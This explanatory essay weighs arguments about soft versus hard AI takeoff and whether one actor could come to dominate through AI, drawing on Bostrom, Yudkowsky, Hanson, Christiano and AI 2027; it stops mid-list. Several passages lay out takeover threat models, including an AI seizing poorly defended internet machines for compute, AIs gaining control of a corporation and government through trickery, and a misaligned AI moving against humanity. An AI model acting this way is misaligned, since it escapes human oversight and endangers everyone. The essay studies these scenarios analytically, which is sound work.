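# Soft takeoff and the expectation that one actor will suddenly dominate through AI

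## What do "soft takeoff" and "single-actor takeover" mean?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some people doubt that this will ever happen. Those who expect it disagree about how long it will last, how much warning there will be and who will hold power at the end. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* looks back on their best-known early dispute, which ran on a blog in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from human-like to unimaginably superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

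The mechanism Yudkowsky had in mind was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do the research better. If this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress, the result is an intelligence explosion.

A soft takeoff, often called a slow takeoff, lasts years and passes through many intermediate systems, each already useful and with widely felt effects. A hard takeoff, also called a fast takeoff or "foom", lasts days to months and comes with little warning from earlier systems. Both terms describe AI's path. Single-actor takeover is a possible result, in which one AI system (or many copies acting as one), one company or one state gains lasting control over everyone else. In a multipolar outcome, several actors of comparable power remain.

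"Soft takeoff" describes a path and "single-actor takeover" describes a result, but the two are easy to confuse. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), the essay that revived Hanson's side of the argument, opens by contrasting "a breakthrough within a small group" with "a continuous acceleration distributed across the broader economy or a large firm". Christiano calls the breakthrough fast and the acceleration slow. His labels therefore cover three things that can vary independently: how long the change takes, whether it comes in a jump, and how many people have a share in it.

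### Duration, continuity and spread

Duration is the simplest of them, though it is harder to say when a takeoff starts. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, the source of much of the later vocabulary, measures from roughly human-level machine intelligence to a machine far more capable than all of humanity put together. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Usage has since changed. Most people in the field would now call a three-year takeoff slow, but it is only moderate on Bostrom's scale.

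Neither end of Bostrom's interval is easy to recognise, because AI may pass humans at some tasks long before others. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, therefore measures takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he separates a capabilities takeoff (what AI is able to do) from an impact takeoff (what it changes in the world). He guessed that the capabilities takeoff would take about three years and that, if AI does what people want, its actual use would take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks. People could therefore disagree about whether the same takeoff was quick, depending on whether they looked at capabilities or impact.

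A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above what the earlier trend predicted. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes Katja Grace's definition, which measures the jump in years of past progress. If performance has been rising by 10% a year and a new system doubles it overnight, that system has delivered about seven years of progress at once. Growth along a predictable curve is not a discontinuity, however rapid it is. The definition's weakness is that it depends on which trend is chosen. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a careful forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong, even though industrialisation took decades and had no single moment of arrival.

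Takeoffs also differ in spread, meaning whether progress is local to one project or many projects advance together and borrow from one another. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about this. Hanson rejected the idea that one project, or a handful, would outstrip everyone else. But as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out, he did not expect slow growth, and has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double on a timescale of months. His view is an example of a takeoff that is fast but shared among rivals.

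A gradual takeoff that one actor wins is also coherent. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, starts from a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", a phrase he had heard Christiano use. In his scenario, the leading AI companies stop sharing their discoveries, all of them speed up, and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months. At 10 to 100 times the speed of industrialisation, six months would bring as much change as 5 to 50 years did then (Kokotajlo himself writes 15 to 150), and that might be enough to overpower everyone else. He has since found a flaw in his argument that such a lead would last, which bears on how likely the scenario is but doesn't make it incoherent.

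In Davidson's model, takeoff can be continuous and still finish within a year. The model measures progress in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that training AI to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do a fifth of them. He also took seriously a gap of only tenfold, because human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and scaling up an AI model by that factor would take roughly ten times the training computation. He thought effective compute could by then be growing a hundredfold each year. That rate would close a tenfold gap in six months without any sudden jump. With his more cautious figures, a 10,000-fold gap and fivefold annual growth, the same smooth process takes nearly six years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares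 the steep version to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours but the slope is too steep to ski down safely.

The textbook chapter *Takeoff* notes that a slow takeoff can also include sudden jumps, if a few surprising breakthroughs happen with quiet years between them.

### Christiano's test

Christiano wanted a definition that people could check, or at least bet on, so he defined takeoff speed by world output, the total value of what the world produces. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if output doubles in one year without that earlier four-year doubling. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

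Doubling times convert easily into growth rates. If output doubles every $T$ years, it grows each year by $g = 2^{1/T} - 1$.

| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose that output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 35% in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output multiplied by 2.13 over the first four years, so the takeoff was slow. If growth in those four years had been 3%, 3%, 5% and 10%, output would have risen by only 23% before the year in which it doubled, and the takeoff would have been fast. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if the world has a few years of plainly abnormal growth before growth becomes extreme. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks people can usually build a somewhat worse version of a thing before they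 build the thing itself.

A third possibility is that world output never doubles within a year, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls "no takeoff".

A bigger worry is that world output is a poor measure of AI progress. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. While the AI part is tiny, it can grow enormously without noticeably changing the total. To illustrate with numbers not taken from the paper, suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third, and in the fourth it multiplies by more than five. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

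Regulation could have a similar effect. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky gives the example that if permission to use self-driving cars widely takes longer than the remaining steps to dangerous AI, economic output will not reflect the capability in time. Kokotajlo also objects to the measure in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. The test is still useful because it forces people who say "slow" to commit to something. But a "fast" result by this measure does not show whether AI itself advanced in a jump or whether one project was responsible.

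### How fast is slow?

Even a soft takeoff would be very fast by any historical standard. Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in hunter-gatherer societies and 909 years in farming societies. It now takes about 25 years. In Christiano's definition of a soft takeoff, output doubles over four years before growth becomes even faster. If output kept doubling every four years, it would multiply about 76 times in 25 years.

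A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* puts the length of the Industrial Revolution at about 150 years, so a transition a hundred times faster would take eighteen months. One ten times faster would take fifteen years. Most of that range is soft in the sense of lasting years, but it would hardly seem slow to governments that need several years to pass and enforce a law.

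The post also objects to people hearing "slow takeoff" and concluding that powerful AI must be far off. Timelines are about how long it takes for advanced AI to arrive, while takeoff speed is about what happens from then on. A smooth takeoff could even bring the most capable systems sooner, because AI would contribute to AI research all the way along instead of being put to serious use there only near the end.

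Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* compares what the rival views predict for physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. On the classic fast view, once AI fully automates AI research, it improves to a staggering level within months through software alone, then achieves in months or less what would have taken human engineers centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop of AI improving AI also needs machines that can build chips, power plants and factories, so it speeds up more gradually and people can see it happening. Even on this view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated. The two views may be closer to each other than to the view of the many sceptics who think automated research would make progress modestly faster, or merely keep it from slowing down.

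### Who takes over, and with what?

Single-actor takeover can mean that an AI system gains control in pursuit of aims nobody gave it, or that people who command an AI use it to gain control. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. An AI can take over against everyone's wishes, including its makers', only if alignment has failed, whereas people can rule the world through an AI only if it does what they want. Solving alignment would therefore remove much of the danger from the AI itself, but it would leave the danger from its owners intact, or increase it, because their AI would then do what they want.

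Kokotajlo distinguishes the two when he explains why he cares about the subject. He did not expect a human group to take over the world, but he thought an unaligned AI in the leading project might. He thought people with an aligned AI might hold back and use their power for something narrower, such as helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

Mixed cases are possible. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines AIs gaining control of the corporation that built or bought them. The corporation then uses lobbying, activism and some trickery, with the help of advanced technology, to gain control of the US government. To an outsider this would look like a company's rise to power. In a comment there, he also describes powerful AI systems that join together and overthrow the human order. This would be an AI takeover, but it would be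 a single-actor takeover only if the coalition held together afterwards.

The "DSA" in that title stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Kokotajlo stresses that having this advantage is different from using it. The holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. The term also doesn't specify a method. An army that no coalition can resist would qualify, and an unmatched ability to persuade or infiltrate might too.

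With these terms in place, the expectation that one actor will suddenly dominate through AI breaks down into a chain of four claims:

1. AI progress becomes very rapid, through a discontinuity or through smooth but steep growth.

2. One actor gets ahead and stays ahead for long enough to matter. The usual measure is lead time, the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do today.

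3. The lead confers control. Better AI turns into a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, including rivals who band together and states with nuclear weapons.

4. The actor uses the advantage, and succeeds.

A soft takeoff does not by definition break this chain of claims. In Kokotajlo's scenario, years of steep growth without a jump satisfy the first claim, and the outcome then depends entirely on the lead. The claims also affect one another. How long a lead has to be depends on how fast the world is moving. Planned Obsolescence describes a decisive advantage as probable if six months' lead in AI translates into centuries' lead in weapons technology, but that would happen only if something like the classic fast view is right. On the sceptics' view, the same six months would produce a slightly better product. The fourth claim also depends on who the actor is. Laws, internal rivals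 and perhaps scruples restrain a government or a company, whereas the risk of failure might be the only restraint on an AI whose aims conflict with human control.

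## Why did many expect a sudden takeover by one actor?

People who expected one actor to take over thought that machines designing better machines would speed up progress and put that actor ahead. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

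Good was hopeful about ultraintelligent machines, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He called the first one "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In that passage he gave no timescale for the intelligence explosion and didn't say how many such machines there would be or who would own them.

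He also left open how much each generation of machines would improve on the one before. Suppose the first machine beats its designers by 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later step adds half as much as the previous step. The total gain will never exceed 20 points, however many steps follow. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink like this. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

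### Yudkowsky's case

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects posts from a 2008 debate, which Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. UberTool makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

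Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

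Yudkowsky therefore had to explain why AI would be different. He argued that an AI could improve the intelligence that does the improving, whereas Engelbart's engineers had better tools but the same brains. His December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so total returns grow as $y = mt$. If the investor reinvests it, $dy/dt = my$, which gives compound growth, $y = e^{mt}$. Human brains had stayed much the same while they produced exponential growth in computing power. Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if growth followed the same exponential curve once the improving computers were doing the research.

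Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to peter out quickly or to run away. A gentle takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called flying through the "soft takeoff keyhole". One commenter objected that the reinvestment equation has no keyhole, because $m$ can take any value and nothing separates slow from fast. Yudkowsky replied to a similar challenge that people would experience only a narrow range of speeds as gradual, so an AI's speed will probably fall outside it. But the speed isn't a random draw from all possible speeds. Another commenter pointed out that people do all the early work on an AI and keep making its parts for some time afterwards, which ties its early progress to human timescales.

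One could also object that the loop already existed, since chip designers use computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked how much faster chips would improve if Intel's engineers in 2008 were given computers from 2018, sealed in boxes so that the engineers gained the speed without learning how the machines work. He admitted that he couldn't answer because he hadn't worked there. If the answer is "not much", the existing loop is weak because people still do most of the thinking, and we can infer little from it about a loop without people.

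Two further arguments in *Hard Takeoff* concern jumps. The first is about insight. Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, and he thought this would happen at around the time its general ability neared the human level. (He also found light support for jumps in the evolution of human brains.)

The second is about spare computing power. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then rents a vast amount of computing power, or takes over poorly defended machines on the internet. If 10,000 times as much computing power makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years of work takes five, and every later improvement runs on all the new hardware. Yudkowsky also noted that processors ran at about two billion cycles a second, whereas a neuron fires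 perhaps a hundred times a second. If the missing piece is the right method, then the longer researchers take to find it, the more unused computing power will be available when they do.

Yudkowsky's case for a single winner also required the gains to stay inside one project. In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe his scenario, in which a small team adds a few deep insights to the published research and builds an AI able to reprogram itself. He compared AI projects to species, which share genes internally but not with one another, because projects at the time mostly wrote their own code and took little from their rivals.

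By 2013 he had a more careful version, which starts from the first man-made nuclear chain reaction. Physicists use $k$ for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile, $k$ was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same $k$, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

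Yudkowsky applies this to intelligence. If $k$ is below 1, self-improvement slows to a stop. If $k$ is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, a view he attributes to Hanson. If $k$ is well above 1 for gains that an AI can reinvest at once, without waiting for a new chip factory, the result is an explosion.

He also lists conditions that would keep the explosion local. There would be few leading projects, and they would keep their research secret. Their designs would differ too much for improvements to transfer. Only one project would have the decisive improvement, and growth would be steepest near the end, so a seven-day lead would become a large technological gap. Any of these conditions could fail on its own. But he adds that "sufficiently huge returns on cognitive reinvestment" would produce one winner almost regardless of the rest. For example, if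 a simple trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would find it in the same five seconds. He says that even he doesn't find this example plausible.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom arranged many of the same considerations into a formula:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a lot of effort achieves little.

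Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low around the human level. He argued that an AI that read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at machine speed could master the Library of Congress within weeks. If the first human-level system ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times more hardware. He conceded that a system that already needed a supercomputer would be much harder to scale up. The reading argument now looks weak, because language models take in a large part of the internet during training, long before they match people at everything. A commenter in a discussion of his book's chapter on takeoff had already objected that both gains were one-offs and had probably been used up.

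That makes the numerator, optimisation power, more important. Bostrom expected it to grow in two stages. In the first, a promising system attracts more researchers and money. The second begins at the "crossover", when the system starts contributing more to its own improvement than everyone else combined.

His worked example starts before the crossover, with constant outside effort doubling the system's capability every 18 months. Constant effort can do that only if recalcitrance falls in proportion as capability rises. Let $x$ be capability as a multiple of its level at the crossover. Then

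$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\,(1 + x)\,x, \qquad c = \frac{\ln 2}{18} \text{ per month.}$$

In the bracket, 1 stands for the outside effort and $x$ for the system's own. The final $x$ comes from the falling recalcitrance.

| Capability (crossover = 1) | Share of effort from the system | Months after crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 12.2 |
| 8 | 89% | 14.9 |
| 100 | 99% | 17.7 |
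| 1,000 | 99.9% | just under 18 |

At 18 months the equation gives infinite capability, so it must stop being true before then. Bostrom expects physical limits to intervene.

This explosion depends at least as much on the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling as on the system's work on itself. If recalcitrance stops falling at the crossover and stays constant, the system still ends up supplying nearly all the effort, but a thousandfold gain takes about 13 years. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to capability, the same gain takes more than 2,000 years. Bostrom offers his figures only as an illustration and says it is unclear how hard the software of a human-level AI would be to improve. His example shows that his conclusion is coherent, but showing that it is likely would require knowing how the returns to AI research behave.

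### Why timing would favour one project

Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff would probably produce a single winner by comparing the takeoff's length with the usual gap between rivals. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the atomic bomb, satellites and human spaceflight, where the follower trailed the leader by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts, but several projects will go through a takeoff together if it lasts decades.

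In between, he thought it "could easily go either way", and a project may win even if its rival has already started. Suppose it takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, his term for a system far beyond all of humanity combined. One project starts six months ahead of the next. The leader finishes in month 12, when its rival is six months in and still three months short of the crossover. The lead is six months throughout, but it matters far more at the end because only the leader has been through the explosive part. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once the first is over the top and speeding downhill.

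The argument assumes that the follower has to repeat the leader's work. Bostrom acknowledged that in many of his historical cases, espionage and published information had helped the follower. But he thought an AI might guard its secrets better than a human organisation, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe or hire.

### Why the leader would use its advantage

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to conquer the world. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the US government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, but Stalin rejected the proposal. Bostrom asks whether what holds people back in such a position would also hold back a superintelligent AI.

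People rarely bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states don't usually risk all their territory for a chance of more, because what they could gain is worth less to them than what they could lose. An AI's goals might not have diminishing returns, so it might be more willing to take such a gamble. People also know that revolutions often turn out badly for those who start them, but a superintelligence might be better at predicting the outcome.

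Conspirators also risk being betrayed by their allies after they win. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty might then turn on the remaining twenty-five. An AI that acts as a single agent doesn't have this problem. Finally, conquering the world by nuclear war would have caused enormous death and destruction, whereas a large enough technological lead might let its holder disarm everyone without killing anybody, or persuade them to disarm.

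Most of these considerations apply to an AI acting for itself. A company or government with an obedient AI would keep its internal rivalries and perhaps its caution, although it would also be tempted because conquest would be easier. Bostrom concludes that a power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to use it to form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This could be a democratic world government as well as a tyranny or a dominant AI.

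### Two recent versions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the danger for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would not share human aims and would be able to kill everyone. Their argument assumes that AI will far surpass human ability and would then defeat humanity. It doesn't assume that one company is well ahead of the others, because on their view no company would control what it had built. It also doesn't assume a takeoff lasting only days, since a machine that took several years to become superintelligent would be just as dangerous if nobody had learned to control it by then.

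AI 2027 also describes a fast takeoff, but its leader has a close rival. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published the scenario in April 2025. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of its contributors, describes AI agents that improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. In an intelligence explosion, AI passes the human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

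By Bostrom's timing argument, a takeoff that short gives the leader a good chance of getting far ahead. In the scenario, China stays close behind by stealing the weights of the leading American AI (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), which spares it the work that produced them. The rivalry then pushes both countries to cut corners on safety.

In AI 2027, the AI developers are large companies that the US government treats much like defence contractors, rather than a team in a basement. The outcomes also differ from the classic picture. If the AI is misaligned, it could move against humanity as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without people. If it is aligned, power ends up with a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch, who are too divided to rule as outright dictators. The scenario therefore depends on rapid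 self-improvement, but not on one developer gaining a lead that rivals cannot close.

The team did not present these dates as its central forecast. By publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, and other members' medians were as late as the early 2030s. The summary suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

### What the authors claimed

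The classic argument is strongest as a conditional: if takeoff is fast enough, one project probably wins. The overall chance of a single winner therefore depends on how likely a fast takeoff is. Bostrom gave his judgements in words, but they can be illustrated with numbers that are not his: a 95% chance that one project goes through takeoff alone if takeoff is fast, 50% if it is moderate and 10% if it is slow. Someone who gives those speeds probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% should put the overall chance at 60%. Someone who gives them 10%, 40% and 50% should put it at about 35%, so only the first person should expect a single winner, even though both agree about what would follow from a fast takeoff.

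Bostrom also wrote that a takeoff "will likely be explosive" and that a slow one was improbable, though he couldn't rule it out. But a takeoff of a few years counts as moderate on his scale, and he didn't predict whether one project would win a moderate takeoff. His argument for a fast takeoff was disputed from the start. *Superintelligence 6* calls it one of the most controversial arguments in his book and finds it unconvincing.

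Yudkowsky did make the forecast, saying in the 2011 debate that there was "very strong reason to believe" that the intelligence explosion would be localised. Hanson had already granted in his opening remarks that there was a small chance of this and that people should work on it. He disputed only the probability. The motion they debated was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. This was milder than either the basement scenario or world domination, since someone could vote for it and still expect many powers to survive.

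People who repeat the argument for a sudden takeover tend to leave out a condition it depends on. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that people often cite recursive self-improvement as a reason to think an intelligence explosion would probably produce a singleton. It argues that this follows only if self-improvement is the fastest way for an AI to make progress. If the AI could advance faster by trading with other projects or learning from them, it would have a reason to stay connected to the rest of the world, and its rivals would share in the gains.

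There was also a practical reason to focus on the lone project. Bostrom observed that private individuals have the most influence when governments aren't paying attention, so he suggested that activists might concentrate on such scenarios even if they thought it more probable that governments would end up in charge. That may be sensible advice about where to spend effort, but it means that the attention a scenario receives is a poor guide to how likely its proponents think it is.

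## How much does showing that it is possible tell us about how likely it is?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom described how one AI project could come to rule the world without breaking any known law of nature. If their story is consistent, such a takeover is possible. But an event can be called possible whether its chance is one in a billion or close to certain. Someone who treats the story as the default is claiming that it will probably happen, so they need to estimate its probability.

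A vivid story can make the probability harder to judge. Each detail, such as a secret laboratory or a rival who is a week too late, makes the takeover easier to picture but adds something else that has to happen. Kaj Sotala, who has written at length on how AI could cause a catastrophe, agrees with critics in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) that the usual scenario comes with "lots of burdensome details".

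### Multiplying the steps

Single-actor takeover needs four steps: rapid progress ($A$), a lasting lead ($B$), a lead big enough to confer control ($C$) and its successful use ($D$). The probability that all of them happen is

$$P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B) \times P(D \mid A, B, C)$$

where the bar means "given that". The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and nobody should read them as forecasts.

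| Step | A doubter | A believer |
|---|---|---|
| Progress becomes very rapid | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| One actor gets and keeps a lead, given rapid progress | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The lead confers control, given such a lead | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The actor uses it and succeeds, given the means | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| All four | 0.04 | about 0.18 |

Someone can think every step in the story is more likely than not and still be right to bet against the whole story at odds of more than four to one. With four equally likely steps, each needs a probability of about 84% for the whole story to reach even odds. So it's consistent to find each part of the argument persuasive and still reject its conclusion as the default expectation.

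The figure for the lead is the chance that one actor gets far ahead, given that AI is already improving very fast. Bostrom's timing argument is a reason to think this chance is higher than it would be in the world as we know it.

Suppose the chances of all four steps depend only on whether AI research keeps yielding results as it gets harder, and there is a 50% chance that it does. Each step has an 80% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The chance that all four happen is the average of $0.8^4$ and $0.2^4$, or about 21%. Multiplying the overall 50% chance of each step gives only about 6%, because it wrongly treats the steps as independent. Rapid progress would be evidence that research keeps yielding results, so once it happens, the chance of a lasting lead should rise from 50% to 68%. The chances of the last two steps rise to 76% and 79% once the steps before them have happened.

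One step can also make another less likely. For example, very rapid progress might alarm governments into seizing or restricting the leading project, which would reduce the chance of a lasting private lead.

### Hanson's burden of proof

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson says the sensible default is to expect AI to progress as computer science and other technologies have, mostly through many small improvements. In his view, someone who forecasts foom is forecasting an exception to this pattern and has to argue for it.

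Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, explains how exceptional it would be for one actor to suddenly dominate through AI. A team with tiny resources would have to become, within hours to months, better than the rest of the world put together at some key task, such as innovation or stealing resources while protecting its own. Other AI teams with similar systems would have to improve much less over the same period. One could believe that machines will soon be far smarter than people, and that a world full of smart machines will grow much faster than ours, without expecting one team to pull ahead this way.

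He also compares AI systems to organisations. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics keep them mostly under control. Hanson and Hanania (2023) return to this comparison in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, where Hanson describes firms as existing "superintelligences" that improve only slowly. The comparison is a fair challenge to the idea that being smarter than individuals is enough to escape control. It is weaker as a forecast, because a firm thinks at the speed of its staff, who can resign, refuse orders or talk to the police. An AI that did most of its own work wouldn't have those limits.

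Hanson's other comparison is with the arrival of farming and industry, the two great changes in economic growth. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* quotes his estimate that a similar transition would speed up growth 60 to 250 times. A world economy that doubles every 15 years would then double every three weeks to three months (Hanson himself writes a week to a month). This record supports the first step in the chain, very rapid progress, but casts doubt on the later steps, because neither farming nor industry left one actor ruling everyone else.

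Hanson is right that an unusual forecast needs unusual evidence, but how much it needs depends heavily on which past cases count as similar, and we can't determine that from the record. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after $n$ trials without an event, the chance of it happening in the next trial is $1/(n+2)$. If the trials are the two growth transitions, the chance that the next transition produces a single ruler is one in four. If they are a thousand important inventions, the chance that the next invention does is about one in a thousand. Evidence that is a hundred times more likely to turn up if a takeover is coming than if it isn't should raise the first estimate to about 97% and the second to about 9%.

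### Is the evidence good enough?

If the case for a sudden takeover has to overcome a presumption against it, the quality of its arguments matters a great deal. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who re-examined these arguments, says in an interview (*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) that they rely on loose concepts and toy models, and that this makes it hard to know whether they apply to the AI systems people will actually build.

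None of the three quantities in Bostrom's equation has an agreed unit, so someone who saw an AI improve slowly despite great effort could always conclude that its recalcitrance had been high. No observation could prove the equation wrong, which makes it closer to a definition than a prediction. It becomes a prediction only when somebody specifies how recalcitrance will change.

The "brain in a box" scenario has a different weakness. It puts a single very capable AI into a world otherwise much like ours. If AI improves smoothly, rivals, regulators and people who guard computer networks will already have many slightly weaker systems by the time such an AI appears. A conclusion about one powerful AI among unaided humans may not apply to that situation.

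This criticism is a good reason not to base a confident forecast on the arguments, but it doesn't show that they are false. They may correctly describe what would happen if an AI could do all its designers' work and improve itself without waiting for anything else. A shortage of good models also doesn't justify confidence that a takeover won't happen, so someone who takes Garfinkel's point seriously should avoid probabilities close to zero as well as those close to one.

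### The wrong comparison?

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had picked the wrong reference class, or set of past cases. Past innovators all had much the same brains, so their record might not apply to an AI that can improve its own. The objection is similar to the Lucas critique in economics, Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern in past data may not hold once a new policy changes the behaviour that produced it.

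Forecasters distinguish an "outside view", which predicts from how similar cases turned out, from an "inside view", which predicts from how the case at hand works. *The Weak Inside View*, a post from the 2008 debate, is named after a modest version of the inside view that settles for rough predictions. A commenter on the post describes the deadlock in the debate, predicting "a qualitative speedup" and complaining that the other side is "just extending the same graph on outward".

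Hanson's own record gives this reply some support. In the 2019 interview he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their specialities had come in twenty years and then extend that pace, because people who think about AI in general tend to overlook messy obstacles. After the progress since then, a century looks much too long. But he was forecasting when advanced AI would arrive, so his error is evidence against relying on past rates of progress but is little evidence about whether one actor would leave the others behind.

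Rejecting a reference class also doesn't produce a better forecast. If nothing in the past resembles advanced AI, we should be more uncertain, and a more specific forecast requires estimating how strongly AI research speeds up further AI research. Yudkowsky's mechanism is a reason to think that growth could accelerate, but it doesn't establish how fast, and it doesn't by itself explain why the gains would stay with one project.

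He also replied that the burden of proof was on people who expected a gradual takeoff. He used the word "antiprediction" for a claim that sounds bold but only denies something very specific. For example, nobody needs special knowledge of the draw to say "This ticket won't win the lottery." He thought his claim that takeoff would probably miss the narrow range of speeds people would find gradual was also an antiprediction.

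How narrow that range is depends on how one measures it. Suppose somebody knows only that takeoff will last between one second and a hundred years. If each tenfold range of durations is equally likely, a takeoff of more than a year has about a 21% chance. If each year is equally likely, it has a 99% chance. Somebody could claim to be assuming nothing in either case, so we need evidence about which way of spreading the probability suits AI. We have that evidence for lotteries because we know how the draw works. Somebody who doubts that one actor will dominate can use the same device, since "No single company will rule the world" also denies something quite specific.

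### When splitting an event misleads

Yudkowsky has also attacked the practice of multiplying steps, which he calls the multiple stage fallacy. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, explains it in a reply to a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog. The reviewer divided the danger into five stages and estimated how likely humanity was to be saved at each:

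- nobody ever builds the dangerous kind of AI (10%)
- ordinary training makes it safe (70%)
- if ordinary training fails, better methods make it safe (70%)
- if those fail too, an alarming near-miss leads people to shut it down (60%)
- if nobody shuts it down, it turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%)

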